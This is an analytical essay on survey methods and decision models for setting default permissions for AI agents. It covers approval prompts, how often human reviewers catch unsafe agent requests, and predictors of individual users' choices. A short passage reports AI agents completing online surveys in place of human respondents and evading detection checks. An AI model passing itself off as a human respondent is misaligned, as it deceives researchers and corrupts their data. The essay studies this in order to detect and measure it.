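Slips can also inflate the middle answer. Suppose 70% of people want "allow", 20% "ask" and 10% "never", and one in five people in each group chooses the wrong answer. Mistaken answers from the "allow" and "never" groups all go to "ask", while those from the "ask" group split evenly between the other two. The survey then shows 58% "allow", 32% "ask" and 10% "never", and half of the "ask" answers are mistakes.

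### What does "ask" mean?

People who deliberately choose "ask" can have different reasons. Some want to see the details and decide each case. Some don't know what they want, and "ask" lets them postpone the decision. Others choose it because it is in the middle and easy to defend. All three groups may be present in existing data, such as Yan's experiment, where people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

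Auspurg and Jäckle suggest a way to detect the last two groups. They also measured weak attitudes by counting how often students skipped attitude questions or chose "neither agree nor disagree", and their main results held. "Ask" differs from "neither agree nor disagree" because it is a real instruction to the agent. But if the people who choose "ask" most often are also the most affected by the order of the sentences, many of them probably have no settled preference.

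The answer options determine how well a survey can separate these groups. The table shows how 100 invented people judge the same action in three formats. The first format offers "allow", "ask" and "never". The second, like the one Wu and colleagues used for data sharing, separates this decision from future ones. In the third, people first say whether they rule the action out altogether. Those who don't must then choose between letting the agent act alone and being interrupted 20 times a week.

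| People | Three options | Four options | Forced choice with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trust the agent with the action | Allow | Yes, always | Act alone |
| 25 want to decide each case | Ask | 15 yes, 10 no; ask next time | Ask |
| 20 don't know | Ask | 10 yes, 10 no; ask next time | 10 act alone, 10 ask |
| 15 pick an easy middle answer | Ask | Yes, ask next time | Act alone |
| 10 rule the action out | Never | No, never | Ruled out |
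| **Share who want to be asked** | **60%** | **60%** | **35%** |

With three options, the company learns that 60% want the agent to ask, but it can't tell that only 25% have thought about it and want to decide for themselves. This ambiguity mainly makes estimates of the overall level and predictions about individuals less accurate. It also distorts a factor's estimated effect if the factor changes why people choose "ask". When a booking can't be cancelled, for example, some people may move from "allow" to "ask" because they want control, and others because they are no longer sure. An ordered model counts both changes as the same step towards "never".

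Unlike the three-option format, the four-option format shows that 70 of the 100 would approve this particular action. It is the best of the three for predicting approval behaviour, since a real prompt also requires a yes or no. But it doesn't explain why people want to be asked again, and it is less suitable for deciding whether the agent should have asked at all, because it assumes the agent has already interrupted them once. Splitting the four-option question into two would make each part easier to read, but a second question can make answers more sensitive to the order of the features.

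The forced choice removes the easy middle answer and makes people weigh control against the interruptions it brings. It is the most useful format for setting a default if the stated number of interruptions is realistic. But it hides uncertainty, because the 20 people who don't know must still choose, and their answers look as firm as anyone else's. Mentioning interruptions may also suggest that the researcher considers them a nuisance.

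Researchers could address both problems by randomly varying the design. One group could be offered "I'm not sure" as an extra option. If 60% choose "ask" without that option and 40% choose it with the option, uncertainty probably accounts for about a third of the original "ask" answers. In the forced-choice version, the number of interruptions could vary randomly between, say, one, five and 20 a week. People who want to decide each case should keep choosing "ask" as the number rises, at least for serious actions, while those who chose it for convenience should switch. The result would still depend on how well people can imagine 20 interruptions a week without having experienced them.

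## Do the scenarios and respondents match the actions and users concerned?

The mix of actions in a survey's vignettes seldom matches the mix that agents carry out in practice, and many respondents have never delegated anything to an agent. Researchers can correct the mismatch in actions by reweighting the answers, but only if they know how often agents take each kind of action. Public data on this are poor. Respondents' inexperience is harder to correct for, because their preferences may change once they have used an agent.

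### How the mix of vignettes sets the average

Suppose 70% of people approve a reversible action and 30% approve an irreversible one. A factorial survey normally shows the two equally often, so average approval in the survey is 50%. If 95% of an agent's actions are reversible, the average over its real actions is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of vignettes, since people's answers are the same in both cases.

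The effect of reversibility is 40 points with either mix, provided it doesn't depend on other features. If it does, the mix of those features matters too. In the booking survey, losing the right to cancel lowered permission by 10 points for free bookings, 20 for $20 bookings and 45 for $200 bookings, an average of 25. If 80% of real bookings were free, 15% cost $20 and 5% cost $200, the average would be about 13 points.

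De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, 2022) found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals gave every level of an attribute an equal chance of appearing. They reanalysed one of these studies, in which 1,583 people chose between imaginary candidates for Congress or the presidency. Two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators.

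When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the values of a congressional candidate's other features equal weight, being a woman made almost no difference to the candidate's support (−0.09 percentage points). Being a woman lowered support by 1.98 points when they matched those features to real Republican legislators, and raised it by 5.69 points when they matched them to real Democrats. The mix of features barely changed the result for presidential candidates, because gender interacted little with the other features.

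The two matched figures are less certain than they look, because they come from a simulation based on a model of the original answers. A direct reanalysis of those answers, for both offices together, gave −2.87 and +2.84 points, with margins of error that both included zero. Reweighting after the fact is imprecise because the researcher has to estimate many interactions between features.

It is therefore better to build the real mix into the survey from the start. But if every factor in the booking survey followed real frequencies and only 5% of real bookings were irreversible, just 240 of the 4,800 answers would concern irreversible ones. As a compromise, De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest varying the main factor evenly and drawing the others at their real frequencies. This requires data on how often the other features occur together. A researcher who knows only how often each occurs separately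 has to assume that no three features interact.

### Why the real mix is hard to know

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and nearly half were for software engineering.

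These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the classifier couldn't always tell a real action from a test. They are also counts of tool calls rather than users or tasks. If one user's agent makes 199 file edits and another's makes a single purchase, purchases are 0.5% of the actions but half the tasks. A survey weighted by tool calls would mostly describe people who use agents for long coding jobs.

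The mix of actions that users are asked to approve is different again. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that allowlists and sandboxes already cover many of its agents' commands, so only a small share need review. Suppose 5% of actions are irreversible, and a product asks the user about all of these but only a tenth of the reversible ones. About 34% of its requests would then concern irreversible actions. The table applies the same invented approval rates, 70% and 30%, to each mix.

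| Mix | Irreversible | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced survey | 50% | 50% |
| Requests shown to users (invented) | 34% | 56% |
| All actions (invented) | 5% | 68% |
| Tool calls in Anthropic's sample | 0.8% | 70% |

A company needs to know the mix of requests to forecast how many its users will approve, and the mix of actions to estimate how much of an agent's work people would accept. If it knows neither, it can follow de la Cuesta and colleagues' advice and repeat the analysis with several plausible mixes. It should also publish the approval rate for each kind of action so that others can apply their own weights.

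### What the vignettes leave out

Weights can't make up for situations that the survey never described, such as technical requests. Surveys of the general public mostly describe bookings, messages and shopping in plain language, whereas a coding agent may ask permission to run a command that the user can't read. A plain-language vignette measures what people would permit if they understood the request. That is useful for writing a rule that the software applies on their behalf, but it is little help in predicting how well they would decide for themselves. To find out, a researcher could show half the respondents the original command. If approval of reversible and irreversible commands is 70% and 30% in plain language but 60% and 55% in the original form, most people can't tell from the command whether it is reversible, even though that affects what they would permit.

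The scenarios also leave out long sequences of actions. Claude Code's median uninterrupted stretch of work is about 45 seconds, but in January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and it considers these figures upper bounds. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

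Someone who judges a single action has no reason to consider how risks add up over many. If each step has a 1% chance of going beyond the user's request, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A person could reasonably allow any one step and still object to the whole run. A survey could cover this by describing the whole run and asking where the agent should stop.

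Rare but severe harms raise a similar problem. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, and an agent makes 50 deletions a day. On average, a user would suffer such a loss about once every 200 days, but a company with 100,000 users would see 500 a day. A respondent who thinks about one deletion may sensibly ignore a risk that the company can't. Stating the risk in the vignette would help, although few people have much feeling for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

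Finally, many actions affect people other than the user. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was among the riskier groups of actions in Anthropic's data, and a survey of the staff who use such an agent would leave out the patients. A permission survey could assign some respondents the role of the person affected, as Guo and colleagues did. If, say, 70% of users but only 40% of the people affected would allow an action, averaging the two figures wouldn't settle whose view should count.

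### Respondents who are new to agents

Even technically minded people may have little experience of delegating tasks to AI agents. Before its main study, *Assistant or Actor?* surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science. A quarter had never used an AI system that takes actions, and another 11% weren't sure. The 20 undergraduates chosen for the main study all knew ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

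For one task, the students had the agent draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent it without showing them the draft, and all 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. These students did not treat asking for an action as approving its final step, although in a vignette "You asked it to send the email" would look like a strong reason to choose "allow".

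Another task was to make a two-day schedule. The agent also saved the schedule as a file without saying so, which surprised eight of the students. Someone who has never used an agent is unlikely to imagine such side effects, and a vignette that reads only "The agent plans your week" wouldn't prompt them to.

The students also wanted approval most strongly for the email, while the other four tasks averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 out of 5. They were asked about these actions only after each task, so the study can't show how much the experience changed their preferences. The emails came from a test account, so no student risked embarrassment, and a 45-minute session shows first impressions rather than settled habits.

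### Do users change, or do different users stay?

Anthropic's data cover a longer period. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience.

One explanation is that people learn to trust the agent with more. Anthropic favours this explanation but notes that the default setting at the time required users to approve each action. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Interruptions may also have risen partly because users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

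Selection could produce the same increase without any user changing their behavior. Suppose 75 of 100 new users are cautious and use automatic approval in 10% of their sessions, while the other 25 are bold and use it in 50%. The average is 20%. If all the bold users stay but only eight of the cautious users stay, the average among those who remain is about 40%.

The figure for experienced users probably reflects some selection. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, someone had to start about five a day, so the figure describes unusually heavy users.

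To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could compare the early sessions of people who later became heavy users with those of people who left. If the future heavy users already approved automatically in 40% of their first 50 sessions, selection would explain the increase. If they started at 20%, their behavior changed, though the cause might be harder tasks or a better product rather than experience.

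The answer affects how long a survey of new users stays useful. If people learn, their first answers may describe only their first few weeks, and researchers should ask the same people again later. If cautious people leave, a survey of experienced users will make the public look more permissive than it is. Researchers would then need to also survey people who stopped using the agent, because some may have left over permissions that didn't suit them.

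### Can AI models answer in place of users?

Simulated respondents would be cheap and could judge any number of vignettes. *PrivacySIM* tested language models against the answers of 1,000 real people from five studies. The models received a person's answers about their experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, then predicted that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The test covered 9,400 person-question pairs.

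The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. The models averaged 38.6%, only 3.3 percentage points higher than without any information about the person. Most questions had four or five possible answers and a near miss counted as wrong, so 40% is better than guessing but far too low for setting anyone's permissions. Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-5.4 scored 39.3%, and its smaller version scored 38.0%.

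Accuracy was lowest for people with a lot of AI experience, at about 37%. The researchers suspect that the models associate experience with willingness to share data, when these users may be more restrictive. Someone who looked only at the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users could make the same mistake.

Wrong predictions about individuals could still cancel out and give a correct average, but *PrivacySIM* did not set out to test this. The polling organisation Pew Research Center reports that simulated answers tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, so a company relying on them could miss a split between people who would allow an action and people who would forbid it. *PrivacySIM* also compared the models with survey answers, so even a model with a perfect score would reproduce any errors in the surveys. Simulated respondents are better for finding confusing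 vignettes before a survey begins than for replacing human respondents.

### AI-written answers in online panels

Researchers may also receive AI answers without knowing it, because some paid participants consult a chatbot or let an agent complete the survey. The most direct evidence on chatbot use is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true figure could be higher, since most of the participants also used other AI services.

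Suspected AI use can be much more common on other platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey on drones and privacy and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying a question and pasting in a long answer. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The suspected users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces and less likely to support strict rules for data. Similar answers in a permission survey could make people look more permissive than they are. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference in answers may reflect the platform or careless clicking rather than AI use.

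Estimates conflict on how many respondents are AI agents working alone. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer elsewhere. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the lead author works for Prolific, whose detector the study used. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Inattentive people may also fail such tests, so these figures are not direct counts of agents.

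The damage depends on how many answers are affected. If a share *c* of the answers comes from AI and the rest from people, then

observed level = (1 − c) × human level + c × AI level

With *c* = 1%, a human level of 50% and an AI level of 90%, the survey result would be 50.4%. If the AI answers don't vary with a factor, its measured effect also shrinks by 1%, so a 20-point effect becomes 19.8 points. With *c* = 40%, the survey result would be 66% and the measured effect 12 points. AI answers might instead vary more with a factor than people's answers do, which would exaggerate the effect.

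A survey of experienced agent users may have a contamination rate above the 1% average. Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of AI assistance roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. So the people whose experience would be most valuable to a permission survey are probably also more likely to let a chatbot answer it.

Removing suspicious respondents helps only a little. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared three methods on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults. Trap questions would have excluded 18% and an automated service 48%, but both improved the data by similar, modest amounts. Matching respondents to voter records would have excluded 64% and did not reduce error.

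Agents may also become more common in survey panels as they get cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agent set-ups complete a survey, including three that ran on a local computer without usage fees. No single check reliably caught all nine, but their written answers differed from people's far more than their ratings did. A permission survey that offers only "allow", "ask" and "never" collects no written answers, so it should also ask respondents to explain at least one choice.

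## How should survey answers be turned into default permissions?

A survey can show how many people would let an agent act alone, but the right default also depends on how much harm an unwanted action does, how much a permission prompt burdens the user, and how often the prompt stops a mistake. Only some survey biases reverse the default. Even an accurate survey doesn't settle what to do when users disagree or when an action affects someone else.

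### When is it better to ask?

Suppose there is a probability *q* that the user does not want what the agent is about to do. If the action runs anyway, the user loses *L*. A prompt costs the user *c* in time and interruption, and stops an unwanted action with probability *d*. If users always approve the actions they do want, then

cost of allowing = *qL* and cost of asking = *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*

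Asking is therefore better when *qdL* is greater than *c*.

Let *L* be 100 and *c* be 2. If prompts stop every unwanted action, the agent should ask whenever *q* is above 2%. If they stop only 13.6% of unwanted actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, the agent should ask only when *q* is above about 15%. The action is no safer in the second case, but most of the prompts would take up the user's time without preventing anything.

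*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) traces the idea to early "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which software compared expected benefits to choose between acting, starting a dialogue and doing nothing. More recent work also penalizes questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the reward for completing a task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before it asks a person. In one example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for a question is 1.5 units or less, but only after three failed searches if it is 8 and after six if it is 60.

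Existing studies give rough values for *c* and *d*. In Yan's experiment, "ask" rules led to 381 prompts that took 3,414.6 seconds in total, or about nine seconds each. If nine seconds equals 2 units, a loss of 100 units equals seven and a half minutes, which might be about right for a file that the user can restore. If someone loses an eight-hour day because of the lost file, the loss equals the time taken by 3,200 prompts. Asking is then worthwhile when *q* is above 0.03% if prompts always work, or above 0.23% if they work 13.6% of the time. A prompt actually takes up more than nine seconds, because an interrupted person also has to find their place again.

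Estimates of *d* vary widely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. With a redesigned prompt that repeated the user's original instructions and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they stopped 76%. In a game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players stopped about two thirds of the threats. The table shows how high *q* must be for asking to beat allowing, with *L* = 100 and *c* = 2.

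| Who reviewed the requests | Stopped | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 14.7% |
| Yan's rules group | 33% | 6.0% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 45% | 4.4% |
| Yan's approval group | 60% | 3.4% |
| Players of the game | 67% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers with the redesigned prompt | 76% | 2.6% |

None of these figures is a reliable estimate for daily use. People who see an unsafe request every other time will probably check more carefully than people who almost never see one. Yan's figures may overstate failures, though, because they count every approval of overreach as a failure, even if the participant was happy to buy the travel insurance.

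The chance of catching a mistake, *d*, also depends on how many prompts people see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as a limited resource. Suppose a user answers 20 prompts a day, each about an action with a 5% chance of being unwanted, and ten extra prompts lower *d* for those 20 from 50% to 45%. At 100 units of harm per unwanted action, the additional missed mistakes cause 20 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.05 = 5 units of harm a day. That adds 0.5 units to the burden of each new prompt, raising it from 2 units to 2.5.

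### When should the rule be "never"?

A "never" rule loses nothing if the user doesn't want the action, but loses the action's benefit *B* if they do. Its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*B*, where *q* is the probability that the user doesn't want the action. With *B* = 20, the best rule depends on *q* and on how well prompts work.

| Prompts stop | Allow if *q* is | Ask if *q* is | Never if *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|
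| 100% | below 2% | 2% to 90% | above 90% |
| 45% | below 4.4% | 4.4% to 24% | above 24% |
| 13.6% | below 14.7% | 14.7% to 16.9% | above 16.9% |

As prompts get worse, the range in which "ask" is best shrinks from both ends and almost disappears in the last row. Yan likewise warns against treating "ask" as a neutral compromise, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often approve. If a company can't get people to read its prompts, it may do better with an alternative. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

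A better prompt also has drawbacks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the redesigned prompt raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds to 33.2 and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%, compared with the conventional prompt. If *f* is the chance that a person refuses an action they want, asking adds an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*fB*. Suppose the burden of answering is 2 units for the conventional prompt and about 4 for the redesigned one. Asking with the conventional prompt is then better than allowing the action when *q* is above about 8%, and the redesigned prompt is better than the conventional one when *q* is above about 10%. These figures are approximate because only 20 people saw each prompt, but they suggest that a product might keep long explanations for its more doubtful actions.

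### Why an approval rate is not the same as *q*

If a researcher scores "never" as 0, "ask" as 1 and "allow" as 2, a mean of 1 could come from a population in which everyone wants to be asked, or from one in which half would allow the action and half would forbid it. A company that saw only the mean would make "ask" the default in both cases, although nobody in the second population chose it.

Even the full set of answers doesn't determine *q*, because a person who chooses "ask" hasn't said whether they would want the action. Suppose 60% choose "allow", 30% "ask" and 10% "never". If people who choose "allow" always want the action and people who choose "never" don't, *q* depends on how often those who choose "ask" would refuse. The table uses *L* = 100, *B* = 20, *c* = 2 and prompts that work 13.6% of the time.

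| Share of cases the "ask" group would refuse | *q* | Best default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | Allow |
| 20% | 16% | Ask |
| 50% | 25% | Never |

The same survey result can therefore support any of the three defaults. The four-option format would narrow the range because it also collects a yes or no, but that answer would still be hypothetical.

The company may also count the harm twice. Someone who chooses "ask" for an expensive booking has probably already weighed the possible loss against the interruption, so the company counts the loss again if it treats that answer as evidence that the action is unwanted and multiplies it by a large *L*. It should either treat the answers as votes for a rule, or ask only whether people want the action and estimate *L* and *c* separately. Using votes is simpler and keeps people's own judgment of the stakes. Separate estimates are better when respondents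 can't know something important, such as how often a prompt fails.

### Which biases change the default?

In an invented example, a company is choosing between "allow" and "ask" for two actions with the same *L*, such as emailing a colleague and emailing a stranger. The survey asks people directly whether they want each action. Prompts stop one unwanted action in five, so the agent should ask when *q* is above 10%.

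| | Don't want first action | Don't want second action | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 6% | 14% | Allow, ask |
| Both overstated by 3 points | 9% | 17% | Allow, ask |
| Both overstated by 8 points | 14% | 22% | Ask, ask |
| Second understated by 10 points | 6% | 4% | Allow, allow |
| 15% of answers are slips | 19% | 25% | Ask, ask |

The 3-point bias doesn't change the defaults because each share stays on the same side of 10%. A uniform 8-point bias changes the first default, but the survey still correctly shows which action more people object to. A selective bias, like the one that social pressure might produce for irreversible actions, can change both the default and which action appears to draw more objections.

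Random slips, which pull every share towards 50%, are a bigger problem here than in most surveys, because a permission default often depends on whether *q* is 2% or 10%. Repeating a question, as in the booking survey, would only narrow the estimated slip rate to between about 11% and 16%. An observed share of 19% could then mean a true share from about 5% to just over 10%, which might fall on either side of the threshold.

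Calculating how large a bias would have to be to change the default is often more useful than guessing its actual size. If 40% of respondents don't want an action and the threshold is 10%, the survey would have to overstate opposition by more than 30 points for "allow" to be the better choice. If only 12% don't want it, a bias of just over 2 points would be enough, and the company should not rely on the survey alone.

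Survey answers are most useful for choosing between "allow" and "ask" when the possible loss is between two extremes. If a mistake would destroy a day's work, the threshold for asking is a fraction of a percent of people objecting, and no ordinary survey could show that so few object. If *L* is less than *c*/*d*, the burden of asking outweighs the loss it prevents, even if nobody wants the action.

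A company might also limit the number of prompts, as *Ask Less, Ask Better* does with its "interruption budgets". It would then ask about the actions with the highest *qdL*, so their order would matter more than the exact level of *q*. A uniform bias in *q* preserves this order if the actions have the same *L* and *d*, but it can change the order if they don't. For example, an action with *q* = 10% and *L* = 200 has an expected loss of 20, and one with *q* = 25% and *L* = 100 has an expected loss of 25. If the survey overstates both shares by 10 points, the expected losses become 40 and 35, which puts the wrong action first.

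### What if users want different things?

Majority rule gives the largest number of people what they want, but it counts every disappointed user equally. Suppose 80 of 100 users want an action and 20 don't, and the loss is *L* = 100 for each unwanted action and *B* = 20 for each wanted action that is blocked. Allowing the action for everyone produces a total loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000, while blocking it for everyone produces 80 × 20 = 1,600, so it should be blocked even though most users want it. Blocking for everyone is better than allowing for everyone whenever the share of users who don't want the action exceeds *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is one sixth here. If the two losses were equal, this threshold would be one half, and the calculation would agree with majority rule.

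With three options, there may be no majority. If 40% choose "allow", 35% "ask" and 25% "never", the most popular answer is "allow", although 60% want something stricter. Because the answers run from permissive to strict, the median answer, here "ask", is a better compromise. A majority would prefer it to either alternative, as long as people who chose "allow" or "never" prefer "ask" to the opposite extreme.

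This method would produce many prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, more than half the answers were "always share" in only one of eight domains, entertainment. In the other seven, the median answer was to ask again. A company that used this method would ask about nearly all data, and people might stop reading the prompts.

A majority can also be careless. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), 307 smartphone users from the US and UK decided whether to give apps access to things such as their contacts and location. The researchers judged access clearly unnecessary in six of the scenarios, but most participants refused it in only four of those. They may have trusted the apps because the apps were well known. A default that followed the majority would have allowed some unnecessary requests.

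Separate defaults for different groups would help if people within a group had similar preferences, but the evidence for grouping people by demographics is weak. Wu and colleagues found that older respondents chose "always share" less often, but found no substantial difference between men and women. In *PrivacySIM*, demographic details alone helped language models least in predicting people's privacy choices. Models given no information about a person tended to predict the choices of an average user, which fit least well for the people most concerned about privacy. A single default based on the average user might also suit those people poorly.

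Facts about the user's situation may be a better basis for grouping users. The scalex.dev article discusses access to a settings file called .zshrc. Some developers keep secret access keys in this file, so letting an agent read it would disclose them. For other developers the risk is much lower, so two developers with identical attitudes could need different rules. Asking during set-up where the keys are stored would be more useful than asking the developer's age.

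### Can a model predict each user's choice?

The alternative is to predict what each person wants. This is the aim of what Michael and Roesner call user-level permissions, as opposed to a product-level policy that applies to everyone. A personal rule would avoid much of the disagreement. *PrivacySIM* reports that the most common answer to each question matched only 54% of individual answers in the data from Wu and colleagues.

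Wu and colleagues' predictor combined two parts. A language model used the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age, use of AI and attitude to privacy. The second part found people with similar decisions and suggested what the user would choose. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time. It was right 66.9% of the time with none of the user's earlier decisions, and 77.7% of the time with one to four of them.

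Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 69.3% were "allow", so a system that always allowed sharing would have been right more often than the predictor without history. But the two make different mistakes, so the next table weights the error rates Wu and colleagues report by the invented losses from above, which are 100 for sharing data against a person's wishes and 20 for withholding data they would have shared.

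| Per 100 decisions | Correct | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3 | 30.7 | 0 | 3,070 |
| Predictor without history | 66.9 | 9.4 | 23.8 | 1,410 |
| Predictor with full history | 85.1 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 670 |

With these loss values, the predictor without history results in less than half the loss of always allowing, although it is right slightly less often. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which system should set permissions.

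The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Wu and colleagues included only "always share" and "never share" answers. They left out the answer "ask again next time", which made up more than half of the survey's responses. Someone who wants to decide case by case would therefore get a firm "allow" or "refuse" from the predictor. The system could pass uncertain cases to the user, but the confident predictions that reached 94.4% accuracy covered only about a quarter of the decisions.

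The 85.1% also measures agreement with further survey answers, not with what people would approve at work. If survey answers matched later decisions 75% of the time, and the predictor's mistakes were unrelated to the mismatches, the predictor would match later decisions about 68% of the time (0.851 × 0.75 + 0.149 × 0.25).

The predictor's accuracy also varied between people and kinds of data. It was above 90% for more than a third of users but averaged 69.7% for the fifth with the lowest accuracy. For payment details, accuracy was 59.1%, and the predictor refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Those errors were cautious, but a user whose agent can't pay for anything may soon turn such a system off.

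Groschupp and colleagues tried to learn preferences from a short statement in each user's own words. Participants described, for example, what information they considered sensitive and when they would trade privacy for convenience. They then made 14,682 decisions about app permissions, and language models made the same decisions with and without the statement. The statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual users from 66.5% to 70.4%.

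Individual results varied widely around this average, from a 55 percentage point rise in agreement to a 33 point fall. The people whose agreement rose most had often written a strong statement and followed it. Some of those whose agreement fell had written that they were permissive and then refused many requests, or the reverse.

Disagreement with the user didn't always mean that the model was wrong. In 611 cases where the two disagreed about whether to allow access, participants saw the model's choice and its reasons. They preferred its choice in 49% of cases, kept their own view in 42% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted the model's choice more often when it was stricter than theirs (60%) than when it was more permissive (27%). Those who switched may have noticed something they had missed, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them. The study can't distinguish the two, and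 nobody saw a comparable argument for their original answer.

A result from Groschupp and colleagues fits the decision rule well. When they accepted GPT-4o's "allow" decisions only at full confidence but its "deny" decisions at 50%, the model handled 64% of requests and never allowed anything that the user had refused. However, in about 30% of its decisions, it denied access that the user had allowed. This trade-off is worthwhile if unwanted access is five times as bad as a missed benefit, but not if the two are equally bad.

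These decisions were about phone apps, and again most had no consequences. Some participants also reported which permissions they had granted on their own phones, which allowed a partial check against behaviour. They had chosen "allow" in the survey for 77% of 472 such permissions. Refusals couldn't be checked in the same way because Android doesn't distinguish a refused permission from one the user has never encountered.

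### Why later use can't simply confirm a default

A company can't tell whether users like a default just from how many keep it. People may also keep a setting because they don't know it exists, because changing it is too much trouble or because they take it as the company's advice. In workplace pensions, far more people take part when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up for the same scheme.

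Suppose half of all users prefer "allow" and half prefer "ask", but 70% of each group never open the settings. If the default is "allow", 85% of users will have that setting, because the 70% who never open the settings are joined by half of the remaining 30%. If the default is "ask", 85% will have "ask". The company could therefore cite the 85% as evidence for whichever default it chose, even though users are evenly split.

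Giving new users one of the two defaults at random would reveal the problem. In the example, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would end up with "allow", and the 70-point gap would show how many people had kept the default they were given. But this estimate assumes that both defaults are equally easy to keep. Users notice an "ask" rule every time they get a prompt, whereas they may not discover an "allow" rule until something has gone wrong.

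That difference can badly distort the result. Suppose again that half the users prefer each rule, but that 90% of those who prefer "ask" keep "allow" when it is the default, while only 40% of those who prefer "allow" keep "ask". Then 95% of users who start with "allow" end up with it, as do 30% of those who start with "ask". The earlier calculation would give 65% as the share of people who never choose, and 30/35, or 86%, as the share of the rest who prefer "allow", when the true figure is 50%. Requiring every new user to choose would avoid this, though some would pick an answer just to get past the screen.

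Changing a default usually reveals more about a user's preferences than keeping it, but it can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users turn off all approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. They may want to be asked about deletions but not about everything else, and have no convenient way to say so. If a company made "allow" the default for every action because of this, it would be mistaking a complaint about the number of prompts for a willingness to allow deletions without being asked.

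Defaults also shape users' habits. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared its approach with confirmation at the end of a task because most agents at the time ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the result. People who have used only such agents may come to expect this, and a later survey would record that expectation as their preference.

### When the action affects someone else

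The calculation so far counts only the user's losses. Suppose an agent is about to tell a colleague why a friend of the user is in hospital. If there is a 1% chance that the user doesn't want the message sent, and *L* is 100, the user's expected loss is 1. That is less than the loss of 2 from a prompt, so the agent should not prompt the user. But if there is a 40% chance that the friend would object, and the friend would lose 50, the friend's expected loss is 20.

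Asking the user may do little for the friend. If the prompt stops only 10% of the messages the friend would object to, it reduces the friend's expected loss from 20 to 18. Even an attentive user might approve the message because they see no harm in it. The calculation therefore has to include the answers of people in the friend's position separately.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people or outside systems than for purely local ones, but it doesn't specify how much weight other people's interests should have. A company could add their expected losses to the user's, in which case a large enough benefit to the user could justify overriding another person's wishes. Or it could require the affected person's consent for some disclosures, whatever the benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* partly takes the second approach.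 It excludes an outside action when the agent doesn't know whether the action is authorised, though the agent may still ask for authorisation, and it limits the probability of severe loss. Average survey answers can inform the first approach, but they can't show whether consent should be required.

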